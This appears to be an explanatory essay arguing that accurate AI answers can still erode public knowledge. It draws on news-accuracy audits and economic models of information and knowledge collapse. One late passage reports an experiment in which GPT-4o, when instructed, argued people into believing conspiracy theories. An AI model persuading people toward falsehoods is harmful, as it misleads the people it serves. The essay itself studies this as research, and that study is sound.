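# How AI answers that are each accurate can still harm public discourse in aggregate

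## How the accuracy of one answer differs from the effect of many

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot answer questions, often by searching the web and summarizing what they find. Search engines have begun to do the same. Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on its results page, usually above the links. Most criticism of these systems as a source of public information concerns their mistakes, such as invented quotations and outdated figures. Another argument is that even if every answer were accurate, a society could become worse informed once enough people relied on them, because of the effects on the sources behind the answers, on people's attention, and on the variety of what people know and say.

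How much this could matter depends on how many people use the systems, and the number who use them for news is still modest. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries in August and September 2026. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports that half of them used generative AI at least once a week, but only 8% used it weekly for news. In the six countries with earlier figures, weekly use for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 9% in 2026. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked a looser question and got a higher figure. Its *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that 21% of UK adults had used an AI tool for news in the past month. These figures cover only deliberate use. Many more people see AI text while looking for something else, and 57% of the Reuters Institute's respondents had seen it in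 a search engine in the previous week.

### Accurate answers, honest answers and aggregate effects

An answer is accurate if, judged on its own, all its statements are true. It is honest if it asserts only what the system has good reason to believe and is not intended to mislead.

An answer can be inaccurate without being dishonest. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. One question was about the share of the world's merchant mariners who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime sources gave 10–12%. An answer that faithfully followed an English source was wrong by the test's standard, but nothing about it looks dishonest. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal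 representations suggest and what it outputs, and a model that repeats what it has just read shows no such mismatch. A speaker can also mislead with only true statements by choosing which ones to leave out.

An aggregate effect is what many answers, given to many people over time, do to what a society knows and discusses. Anyone with a reference book can check the accuracy of one answer as soon as it appears. To find an aggregate effect, a researcher has to compare a population before and after it receives the answers, and study its information environment, meaning the sources, channels and habits through which people produce, find and check information. Grey and Segerie classify harms of this sort as systemic risks, which "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". Their example is a flood of AI-generated content that makes truth hard to tell from fiction, which still depends largely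 on falsehood, whereas the argument about accurate answers concerns harm that can occur without it.

### A council budget with twenty facts

Suppose a town council publishes a budget containing twenty facts that residents would want to weigh: a rise in parking charges, shorter hours at the library, a loan for a sports hall and so on. Ten residents each learn three of them. In one version of the story every resident has a separate source (a newspaper, a councillor's newsletter, a neighbour who sat through the meeting), and chance decides which three facts each picks up. A single resident then misses any given fact with probability 17/20, or 0.85. All ten miss it with probability 0.85^10, which is about 0.20. Between them the ten can expect to know

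20 × (1 − 0.85^10) ≈ 16

of the twenty facts. In the other version all ten ask an assistant and receive the same accurate answer with three facts in it. Between them they know three. With a hundred residents the separate sources would cover practically the whole budget, and the shared answer would still cover three facts.

Each resident knows as much in one version as in the other. Thirty true statements reach the residents either way, and a fact-checker who went through them one at a time would find no errors in either version. The versions differ only in how much the residents' facts overlap. When the residents meet to argue about the budget, there is an 80% chance that somebody in the room knows about the library if they used separate sources. If they all got the shared answer, nobody knows about the library unless it was one of the three facts in that answer.

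The example makes generous assumptions. Real news sources copy one another, and if all ten led with the same tax rise and picked only their other two facts at random, the group would know about 14 facts instead of 16. Scattered knowledge is also useful only to people who talk to each other. Two residents who learned at random have on average less than half a fact in common, which gives them little to talk about, whereas the assistant's users share all three. An assistant might also pick the three facts that matter most, or tell people more than they would otherwise have learned. A single answer that listed 17 of the facts would teach the town more than the ten separate sources, if people read all of it. The example therefore shows only that the accuracy of each answer and the amount each person knows do not determine how much the group knows.

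### How evaluators score answers

Evaluators mostly use one of two methods. A fact benchmark is a list of questions with reference answers, scored by the share of replies that match. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, built CitizenQuery-UK, which checks models' answers about public services against the government's website, gov.uk. Suzgun and colleagues generated 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions from BBC articles and used software to extract each chatbot's choice.

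The alternative is to have people read replies and mark them. The consumer organisation Which? gave each reply up to 20 points on each of five criteria, including accuracy and honesty. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks of putting the same questions to leading models every day, with staff annotating the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Developers also use ratings of this kind in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate replies, and developers tune the model towards the ones that raters prefer.

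Whatever the method, the overall score is normally an average of the marks for individual replies. Each mark depends only on one reply and the standard for it, so replacing ten different true replies with ten copies of one true reply would not change the average. No score calculated this way would detect the problem in the council example.

Accuracy scores also don't measure which sources an answer cites or whether users read them. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, yet they scored 85.0% and 90.4% on questions written from BBC articles. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, so a low citation rate may mean only that a company complies. The researchers gave credit for a correct answer from any source, which is sensible in a test of accuracy. But the scores would be the same whether every user went on to read the BBC or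 none did, and whether a user asked one question or stayed all evening.

One of Full Fact's criteria, consistency, can even favor models that narrow what the public knows. It rewards a model for giving materially the same answer to the same question over time and across rewordings. Someone asking about a benefit entitlement needs that consistency. But on a question with twenty relevant facts, a perfectly consistent model leaves its users close to the situation of the town where everybody knows the same three.

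Evaluators could measure more than accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues counted citations across all the answers in their study and found that the chatbots drew on materially different pools of sources about the same events. Accuracy scores don't capture this variety, but evaluators can measure it by comparing answers with each other. Measuring what happens to the sources and how people use their time requires other data, such as publishers' accounts and surveys of media habits.

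### Three routes from true answers to collective harm

Source erosion is the decline of those who produce original information when others deliver it without sending them readers or income. In *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, Gorchinskaya predicts that many news providers will collapse once readers stop leaving the assistant, and that those who remain will have something to sell or a case to push. She expects the loss of sources to eventually make the answers worse too. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) states that AI answers generate very little click-through to original sources.

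A system captures attention when it holds people's time and focus beyond what their own aims require. According to Press Gazette, Ofcom estimates that British adults spend 72 minutes a day on news, including eight on publishers' own websites. An assistant that kept people chatting could take some of that time without telling them anything false. Gorchinskaya forecasts that future operating systems will keep each user in a personalised bubble.

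Flattening of views means a fall in the variety of facts, framings and opinions across a population. In a conversation published in *AI and Epistemic Risk* (Hendrix, 2024), the information scientist Elise Silva worried that ready-made synthesis would make perspectives and arguments more alike, and that people would lose the hard-won skill of comparing sources. The council budget is a simplified example of flattening, and experiments are needed to test whether real assistants narrow the range of people's opinions.

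These routes all involve what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit to people who are not party to an exchange. When a resident asks an assistant about the budget, the resident gets a quick, correct answer and the company gets a user. But the local paper that sent a reporter to the council meeting loses a reader, which slightly hurts the neighbours who would have relied on its next investigation. They have a stake in the paper's work whether or not they subscribe, because published news is close to what economists call a public good, something that many people can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who don't pay. Externalities can also be benefits, since the resident may pass the correct answer on to a neighbour. The exchange alone doesn't show whether the net effect is good or bad, and economists have built models to work out when it turns negative.

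### How often assistants get the news wrong

Perfect accuracy is an idealisation, and current systems are some way from it. One of the largest tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists then judged the replies without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025). They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the more than 3,000 replies.

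The headline of Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* presents the figure as a rate of mistakes, but the article reports major accuracy problems in only 20% of replies. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues more often, in 31% of replies. Gemini had them in 72% of its replies, and every other assistant in fewer than 25%. There were signs of improvement. According to ASIS International, 51% of replies had significant issues in the BBC's first test, from February 2025, compared with 37% in the later study.

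The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the figures from October 2025. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish readership-research body repeated the exercise and got similar results.

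Suzgun and colleagues made the most careful measurement from 2026, over two weeks in February. Mean accuracy was 88.1%, ranging from 69.0% for the older GPT-4o-mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Multiple choice raises scores, though. In a one-day check in April, the same systems scored 86.9% when given options and 70–71% when they had to produce the answer themselves. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, against 89–91% elsewhere. When the researchers added a subtly false premise to the questions, models that had scored 88–96% fell to between 19% and 70%.

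Other figures vary with the questions and the grader. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a test by the startup Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The startup's own AI model graded the answers, so the figure calls for some caution. Full Fact found that many answers were reliable but that chatbots repeatedly presented outdated rules as current. For ordinary open questions about recent news, it seems fair to estimate that between one in ten and one in three answers from the systems tested in the first half of 2026 contained an error.

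Despite error rates like these, the argument here assumes no errors, in order to separate the harm that errors cause from harm with other causes. If a town ends up misinformed after its assistant got the budget wrong and its newspaper closed, nobody can say how much of the damage better answers would have prevented. Any harm that remains when errors are assumed to be zero needs a remedy other than fewer errors. The assumption also keeps the argument from weakening as systems make fewer mistakes. The best systems scored about 60% on a comparable test of current events in 2022 and about 95% in the test of February 2026, though Suzgun and colleagues themselves call this comparison imprecise.

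Assuming that every answer is accurate leaves out how errors and aggregate effects reinforce each other. Suzgun and colleagues saw similar wrong answers recur across all four companies whose chatbots they tested, so asking a second chatbot would not always have exposed the mistake. They also traced over 70% of errors to a failure to retrieve the right source. With web search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. An assistant can be accurate about yesterday's council meeting only if somebody attended it and published what happened, so assuming perfect accuracy indefinitely also means assuming that such sources survive.

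## The argument that honest answers can do collective harm

Accurate answers depend on people who go on finding things out, and the argument for collective harm starts from that dependence. The economists Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026), in *AI and the Future of Humanity’s Knowledge*, describe two systems for answering questions. The older one is other people, including doctors, neighbours and newspapers that pay reporters. The newer one is AI, which is faster and cheaper but builds its answers from what people have produced. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

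1. The world keeps changing, so a society needs new information all the time, and on many subjects only people can supply it for now.
2. Finding things out costs money and effort. Those who do it recover the cost only from the people who come to them, although many others benefit.
3. An AI answer based on their work gives readers what they wanted without the visit.
4. As more people rely on such answers, finding things out pays less, and people do less of it.
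5. A society can therefore end up with less knowledge than before, even if every answer it received was true.

None of these steps involves a mistake or an attempt to mislead, so they apply even to an honest system. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet also think that AI cuts the cost of disinformation far more than the cost of careful reporting, which would make matters worse, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. It does depend on AI being good enough that people stop consulting the sources but not good enough to do the sources' work. They believe this is the case today, though they grant that the human advantage in investigation may narrow. They also mention a loss unrelated to income. Someone who asks a machine instead of a neighbour gets only the answer, without the context they didn't ask for or the contact that keeps up the acquaintance.

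The steps show only that a loss is possible. Economists have built two mathematical models to work out when that loss outweighs the benefits of AI. One is about publishers who earn money from visits, and the other is about ordinary people, who add to common knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems.

### Publishers that live on visits

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model many small news producers who earn advertising money when people visit them. Much of the paper is about lies, but one part assumes, as a benchmark, that all news is true. In the model, producers publish only true news when enough readers can tell truth from falsehood and lies are not much cheaper to produce, because then no producer gains by lying.

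Readers decide how much time to spend looking for news. If producers publish an amount I of new information in a period, readers spend v × I^σ minutes on it, where v is the value of new information and σ is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling the news therefore less than doubles the time. A share of that time, λ, goes to intermediaries such as AI assistants. The remaining 1 − λ goes to the producers themselves, and each additional piece of news earns its producer

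(1 − λ) × v × I^(σ−1).

The more a producer publishes, the more an additional piece costs. That cost is c × I^(ε−1), where c is the general level of costs and ε is greater than 1. Producers expand until the last piece only just pays for itself. Setting its revenue equal to its cost gives the flow of new information:

I = ((1 − λ)v/c)^(1/(ε−σ)).

Information also goes out of date. If Q is the stock of information in circulation and a fraction δ of it loses its relevance each period, then

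change in Q = ((1 − λ)v/c)^(1/(ε−σ)) − δQ.

The stock settles where the new flow exactly replaces what has gone stale.

Value and cost both depend on how much people already know. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that when there is almost no information, producing more is prohibitively expensive, because reporters need something to start from. When there is a great deal, one more fact is worth very little. The ratio v/c therefore starts at zero, rises as information accumulates, and eventually falls back to zero. A society with no information can't produce any, so a stock of zero is always a possible resting point, which they call information collapse.

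A rise in λ lowers the flow of new information at every level of the stock but does not slow the rate at which old information goes stale, so the two balance at a lower stock. This holds for all permitted values of ε and σ, because ε is always larger than σ. Readers get nothing in exchange, since a higher λ by itself only changes where they spend their time.

To draw their graphs, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose ε = 1.5, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, and a value-to-cost ratio that comes to Q^3 × e^(−0.6Q) in the basic case. With these numbers the exponent 1/(ε−σ) is 1, and any resting point other than zero has to satisfy

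(1 − λ) × Q^2 × e^(−0.6Q) = 0.75.

For most values of λ below one half, this equation has two solutions. The stock settles at the larger one. The smaller one is a tipping point, and a stock that falls below it declines to zero.

| Share of search time that bypasses producers (λ) | Stock settles near | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.51 or more | 0 | none: every stock runs down |

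The paper plots λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, and the other rows follow from the same equation. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the producers' share of readers' time by a quarter and the stock by about a fifth. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the remaining share by only a sixth, but the stock by 30%. This happens because Q^3 × e^(−0.6Q) is highest when Q is 5. Above that level, a shrinking stock makes new information more valuable relative to its cost, which limits the decline, but below it each loss makes the next piece of reporting less worthwhile. Once λ passes about 0.50, no positive stock can sustain itself, so the stock drops from more than 3 to zero without settling in between.

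Even when collapse is not inevitable, a temporary shock can push the stock below the tipping point. At λ = 0.5, a shock that removed a tenth of the stock, such as a wave of newspaper closures in a recession, would permanently reduce it to zero. At λ = 0.2, the shock would have to remove three quarters.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose these figures to illustrate the shape of the curves, not to estimate real values, and the units of Q have no meaning outside the model. They list measuring λ as future work. The figures are therefore not evidence that real journalism fails when half of all search time bypasses publishers.

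### Better transmission and the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

AI takes readers away from publishers, but it also helps people find, translate and understand what others have published. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet represent this benefit with a second quantity, γ, which measures how efficiently information spreads. They suggest thinking of the stock Q as a pie and of γ as the share of it that any one person can reach, so the amount a person can use is γ × Q.

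Higher efficiency makes reporting cheaper, because reporters too can find and process material faster, but it also makes new information less valuable to whoever gets it first, because everyone else has it soon afterwards. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a similar point about financial markets in 1980. If share prices reflected everything anyone knew about a company, investors could learn it all from the price, and nobody would pay for research. But without research, prices would have nothing to reflect. A perfectly informative market therefore can't exist as long as information is costly to collect, a result known as the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. An assistant that instantly passed on everything any reporter discovered would give newspapers the same reason not to pay for reporting.

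In one of the paper's examples, γ rises from 1 to 1.4 while λ stays at 0.2. The stock of information, Q, falls, but whether each person ends up with more or less usable information depends on whether γ is cubed in the value-to-cost ratio. The paper prints this ratio as γQ^3 × e^(−0.6γQ). If only Q is cubed, the stock falls from 6.2 to 3.4, and usable information per person falls from 6.2 to 4.7. However, the paper also states that value and cost depend on the product γQ, which would mean cubing γ as well. In that case, the stock falls only to 5.2, and usable information rises to 7.3.

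The detail also changes how fragile the system is. Collapse becomes unavoidable once λ exceeds about 0.30 with the formula as printed, or about 0.64 with γ cubed. Better transmission therefore brings collapse closer in one version and protects against it in the other. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say that γ could have either effect, and the example illustrates how little the general theory settles.

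Usable information follows the same path in both versions. It jumps to about 8.6 as soon as efficiency improves, because the old stock is still there and people can suddenly reach more of it. Then it declines as producers cut back. The authors write of the moment just after the jump, "Everyone praises the transformative role of the new technology." An evaluation at that point would show a large gain and miss the later decline, even if it measured everything correctly.

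### Errors as a brake

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call the errors of current AI systems "a natural brake" on the move away from primary sources. People who can't fully trust an answer check it at the source, and the visit earns the publisher some money. As answers improve, people have less reason to check. In the paper's limiting case, where AI is reliable enough for people to get all their information through it, nobody has an incentive to produce new information.

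If this is right, reducing the error rates that the BBC and others have measured would do some harm that none of their scores could measure. But this claim is weaker than the rest of the model, because accuracy doesn't appear in the equations. The authors choose the value of λ, and the idea that more accurate answers raise it is a conjecture about how readers behave. It would fail if readers mostly visit publishers for reasons other than checking, such as habit or wanting the whole story. It would also fail if readers already skip the sources despite the errors, since more accurate answers could then do little to reduce checking further.

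The model also leaves out several things that might keep publishers in business. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet deliberately exclude subscriptions, on the grounds that most observers agree on the limits of that business model. The model's producers have no reputation to protect and receive no payments from AI companies. Total reading time in the model doesn't grow when an intermediary makes news easier to find, although the authors cite studies in which news aggregators increased the demand for news as well as diverting it. The AI companies in the model make no decisions. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that a monopolist would have a reason to leave publishers enough visits to survive, because its answers depend on those publishers. Competing companies might each take as much as they could, since each would bear only part of the damage.

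The paper's result is therefore conditional. If publishers depend on visits for income, and intermediaries take a growing share of those visits without paying publishers or enlarging the audience, the stock of true information shrinks, and past some point it collapses. The conclusion follows from these conditions, but readers can dispute whether the conditions hold.

### Advice that replaces learning

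In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and his MIT colleagues Kong and Ozdaglar examine what people learn when they work something out for themselves. Their model includes no publishers or advertisers. One of their examples is a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer's main reward is a program that works again. Writing up the solution on a public forum for programmers, such as Stack Overflow, would help many strangers but do little for the engineer.

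The authors divide knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how diseases or financial markets work, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's plans for retirement. A good decision needs both. They model what they call agentic AI, a system that gives each person recommendations fitted to their own case and may act on them.

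They measure each kind of knowledge by its precision, a statistical term for how tightly a person's guesses cluster around the truth. X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of one person's knowledge of their own situation. G is the probability that a guess succeeds, meaning that it lands within a fixed distance of the truth. G is 68% when precision is 1, 95% when it is 4, and 99.7% when it is 9.

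Precision about one's own situation has three sources, which simply add up:

Y = p + b × e + τ.

Here p is what the person knew already, e is the effort they put into learning, b is how much they learn per unit of effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. In the simplest version of the model, where each kind of knowledge is useless without the other, a person's payoff is the chance of getting both guesses right, minus the cost of effort:

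payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α.

The number α, which is greater than 1, determines how steeply the cost of effort rises. (In the fuller version, general knowledge can have some value by itself.) People choose the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

b × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(α−1),

where g is the amount by which G rises when precision goes up slightly. The left side is the return to effort. It grows with X, because knowing one's own situation is more useful to a person who understands the general subject. It shrinks as τ grows, because a person whose advice is already good gains little from knowing a bit more. General knowledge therefore encourages people to learn, and accurate advice discourages them. The people in the model aren't lazy or deceived. They have good advice and sensibly put their effort elsewhere.

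Their effort, however, also used to leave something behind for others, which the authors call a thin public signal. The next generation inherits this year's general knowledge plus whatever this year's learners added, minus what has gone out of date:

next X = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + k × e)).

Σ² is how much the world changes in a period, and k is how much each unit of effort adds to the common stock, which is larger when bigger communities pool what they learn. The externality in the model is that one person's contribution is too small to notice, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. AI does not appear in this last equation and affects general knowledge only by changing e.

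### When general knowledge collapses

Whether general knowledge merely declines or disappears depends on how strongly people respond to a weaker incentive. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the return to it falls by 1%. In this model, the elasticity equals 1/(α−1), and its critical value is 4.

The elasticity threshold of 4 comes from the case where very little general knowledge is left. When the stock of knowledge X is small, its value in the next period is approximately X + k × e − Σ² × X^2, so people must supply effort in proportion to X^2 to keep it from shrinking. But for small X, the chance G(X) is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people choose is proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))). If that exponent is greater than 2, which happens exactly when the elasticity is greater than 4, effort falls faster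 than the amount needed to maintain the stock, and the remaining knowledge is gradually lost.

With an elasticity of 4, effort responds very strongly to the return to learning. Halving the return cuts effort to a sixteenth, compared with a half at an elasticity of 1.

If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge has one stable level above zero and returns to it after any disturbance. More accurate AI lowers that level, so general knowledge still erodes, but it does not get trapped at zero. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, gives professions with mandatory training as an example of this kind of "sticky" learning.

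Above 4, general knowledge has two stable levels, one high and one at zero, with a tipping point between them. More accurate advice lowers the high level and raises the tipping point, so a community that was once above the tipping point can end up below it and decline to zero. At a critical level of accuracy, the high level meets the tipping point and disappears, and every community then ends at zero, whatever its starting point. As in the publishers' model, the final drop is sudden.

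Larger and better-connected communities can tolerate more accurate AI before this happens, because each person's effort teaches more people. But for large communities, the critical accuracy rises only with the logarithm of k, the size of the pool, so tolerating advice twice as precise would require squaring k.

### Why welfare rises and then falls

Even without a collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues find that more accurate advice can leave people worse off. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that general knowledge has precision 4 and people's knowledge of their own situations has precision 1. They guess both correctly 95% × 68%, or about 65%, of the time. If an AI raises the precision of their personal knowledge to 4, their success rate rises to 91%. But they then learn less, and general knowledge may gradually decline. If its precision falls to 1, the success rate returns to 65%, and people have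 gained only the effort they saved. If it falls to 0.25, the success rate drops to 37%.

By the same arithmetic, the damage comes at high accuracy. Raising the precision of advice from 1 to 4 adds 27 percentage points to the chance of a good guess, but raising it from 4 to 9 adds only 4 points. Eventually, improvements to the advice hardly help anyone, but they continue to discourage learning. By then general knowledge has become scarce, so each further loss of it does more harm.

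The paper proves that long-run welfare, measured as a typical person's payoff once everything has settled, rises with the AI's accuracy up to some level and then falls. The result requires a mild technical condition on how much people know about their own situation beforehand. The best level of accuracy can be zero, in which case any improvement in the AI does harm in the long run.

This part of the result doesn't require a high elasticity. Where effort responds weakly, there is no trap, but welfare still peaks and then declines toward zero as accuracy increases without limit. The elasticity determines whether a disaster happens suddenly at some finite level of accuracy.

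In the collapse-prone case, the accuracy that maximises welfare is also close to the accuracy that causes collapse. The paper shows that the ratio of the first to the second approaches 1/α for very large communities. An elasticity above 4 means that α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. The paper proposes a cap on accuracy, but anyone setting it would have little room for error.

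This model is stronger support than the natural brake for the claim that greater accuracy can worsen the aggregate, because accuracy is one of its variables and the harm follows from its equations. But it deals with a different sort of accuracy, the precision of personal advice. In the basic version, the AI tells people nothing about the wider world. An assistant that accurately summarized the council budget would supply general knowledge, which in this model makes people want to learn more.

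### Objections to the learning model

Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely theoretical". They prove that, under certain conditions, sensible people with accurate advice can together deplete their shared knowledge, but they don't try to show that any real society meets those conditions. Popular summaries dropped this qualification. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that social media posts turned a conditional result into a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge.

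Their main criticism of the model itself is that its conclusions depend on the elasticity of effort, which the original paper does not measure. They expect it to vary widely. Physicians, lawyers and engineers keep learning because of licences, legal liability and their reputations, and Acemoglu and colleagues say something similar about medical training. It is hard to believe that surgeons would cut their learning to a sixteenth because its immediate usefulness had halved. A steep drop seems more plausible for people who learn only to get a task done, with no one checking. If elasticities differ this much, collapse would be a risk in particular fields, and a single figure for a whole society would hide which ones.

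Measuring the elasticity wouldn't quite settle the matter, because the threshold of 4 depends on the chosen formulas. One extension of the model changes how closely the public by-product follows private effort. If the by-product falls with the square of effort, because half-hearted learners leave almost nothing for others, an elasticity above 2 is enough for collapse. If it falls only with the square root of effort, the elasticity has to exceed 8.

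Kallel and El Louadi also object that the basic model lets AI consume general knowledge but never produce any. They point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures that any biologist can use. AI might also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that each hour of human effort contributed more. People relieved of routine problems might spend their time on harder ones, but the model cannot represent this shift because it contains only one kind of task.

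The original paper partly anticipates this with two extensions. The first adds a steady inflow of general knowledge from machines. The stock of general knowledge can then no longer collapse completely, but it still falls as personal advice becomes more accurate. In the second, AI improves the pooling of human knowledge, but general knowledge still vanishes at very high accuracy unless pooling improves fast enough. Neither extension has the machines' own contribution grow with the quality of their advice. Kallel and El Louadi sketch a version where it does, and the stock can rise. Which version fits probably depends on the subject, since a system can work out a protein's shape from existing data, but not what a council decided last night.

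One of the tests Kallel and El Louadi propose is of limited use. They treat an eventual decline in the quality of AI advice as the theory's most distinctive prediction, because AI depends on the knowledge that is disappearing. In the original equations, however, the precision of AI advice, τ, stays fixed even as general knowledge goes to zero, and people are worse off because they can no longer make use of the advice. If AI advice stayed excellent for decades, that would count against Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version but not against the original.

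That outcome depends on the strong assumption that personal advice has no value to someone without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues justify it with the example of a doctor who observes a patient's symptoms but can't treat the disease without understanding it. The assumption looks much less reasonable for the patient, since someone who takes the right dose of the right medicine usually gets better without knowing any pharmacology. If advice had even a little value by itself, people would still make some effort to understand their own situation after general knowledge had gone. Some of what they learned would reach others, so the stock of general knowledge could not remain at zero. The erosion could still be severe, but the complete collapse in the paper's title would not occur.

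In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Fetzer thinks the model understates the danger. In his view, markets already reward firms for selling predictions about individuals and underpay those who check and replicate findings, so AI speeds up a shift that had already begun. He offers this as an opinion, without a model or data of his own.

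Another objection is that every generation in the model consists of identical people who live for one period and learn only for their own benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that real societies also contain older people whose main work is to pass on what they know. She borrows the idea from anthropologists who explain long human lifespans by the help grandmothers give younger relatives. An experienced nurse who trains novices isn't doing it to solve a problem of her own, so an AI that solves such problems gives her no reason to stop. Even a few such people would keep some general knowledge flowing after everyone else had stopped learning. Robbins compares their effect to that of the machine inflow in the extended version of the model, which removes the zero-knowledge trap.

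She is right about the mathematics, but although the lowest possible level of general knowledge in that extension is above zero, it may be very low, and more accurate advice still lowers it. The inflow that Robbins relies on also depends on how experienced teachers learned. The nurse learned her trade as a novice by working through cases herself. If today's novices let an assistant do that for them, they will have less to teach in thirty years, and the inflow would shrink one generation late. Testing this would take a model with overlapping generations, in which what people can teach depends on what they learned when young. Neither Robbins nor Acemoglu and colleagues develop such a model.

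## The arguments for judging AI by accuracy and for expecting society to adapt

The models of Stiglitz, Acemoglu and their colleagues describe how true answers could deplete shared knowledge, but they give developers little guidance on what a chatbot should tell someone who asks about parking charges. One rival position is that developers should be responsible only for the truth of each statement. Another is that readers, publishers and institutions will adjust to AI as they adjusted to earlier media. A person can hold both, although the fullest defence of the accuracy standard includes an argument against relying on markets.

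### A standard for single statements

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) was the first full statement of the accuracy standard, published a year before ChatGPT appeared. It argues that AI systems should be judged by whether their statements are true rather than by whether they believe them, because outsiders can compare a statement with the world more easily than with a machine's beliefs, if it has any. Under a rule that required only honesty, a system rewarded for stating a falsehood could also pass the test by coming to believe it.

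Nobody always knows what is true, so Evans and colleagues soften the rule against false statements. They apply it only to statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and only when AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise this. They call these statements negligent falsehoods. The chatbots that took their figure for Indian mariners from English-language maritime sources made an error, according to the BBC, but hardly a negligent one. The standard can rise as the technology improves, and it can be higher for legal advice than for television recommendations.

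Evans and colleagues also considered a rule against harmful falsehoods. They preferred to judge the words alone, because otherwise somebody would have to trace what happened after each statement. Aggregate effects are even harder to trace, because each answer may do no measurable damage on its own.

A rule that outsiders can check also makes it possible to assign blame. For a negligent falsehood, Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible if the system was built carelessly, or the "principal" (whoever deployed it and set its aims) if it was directed badly. They would penalise neither if the mistake came from an outside source that was reasonable to rely on. Blame is much harder to assign when several assistants, a search engine and readers' own habits have all contributed to a local newspaper closing after five years of falling visits.

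The argument about power is perhaps the most persuasive. To manage aggregate effects, a company would have to decide how much disagreement a country needs, which publishers deserve visits and when a user has had enough. Few people would want a handful of firms to make those choices. Evans and colleagues worry even about the narrower job of judging truth. The worst outcome they imagine is a political faction controlling the body that rules on what is false, much like Orwell's Ministry of Truth. They would therefore let AI systems voice almost any opinion with suitable caveats, and they favour several competing or decentralised evaluators over a single one. An agency in charge of the health of public debate would have far more discretion than any of these evaluators, and its verdicts would be harder to check.

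Evans and colleagues would like AI to be "broadly truthful", which includes not using true statements to mislead, but they found that idea too vague to enforce. They concede that their narrower rule doesn't cover why a system made a statement or how listeners took it, and that it almost always permits silence. Their partial remedy, which they call truthfulness amplification, is for users to ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. The system would have to answer truthfully, so a user could expose a slanted summary even without a rule against slant. This should help people who already suspect that something is missing, but a resident who has never heard about the library's shorter hours has no particular reason to ask.

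Fact-checkers and broadcasters who score chatbots today use much the same standard, and recent experiments provide evidence for it that Evans and colleagues did not have. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.7 points when it argued in favour. The ordinary version was about equally effective in both directions. When the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the model was still free to promote the conspiracy but was far less successful at doing so.

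This is good evidence that a rule about individual statements can change what people believe. But Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and anyone who controls the model's instructions could remove the rule.

### What people learn from chatbots

The accuracy standard matters mainly if people learn from accurate answers, and several experiments suggest that they do. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one of the largest, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election and found that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote.

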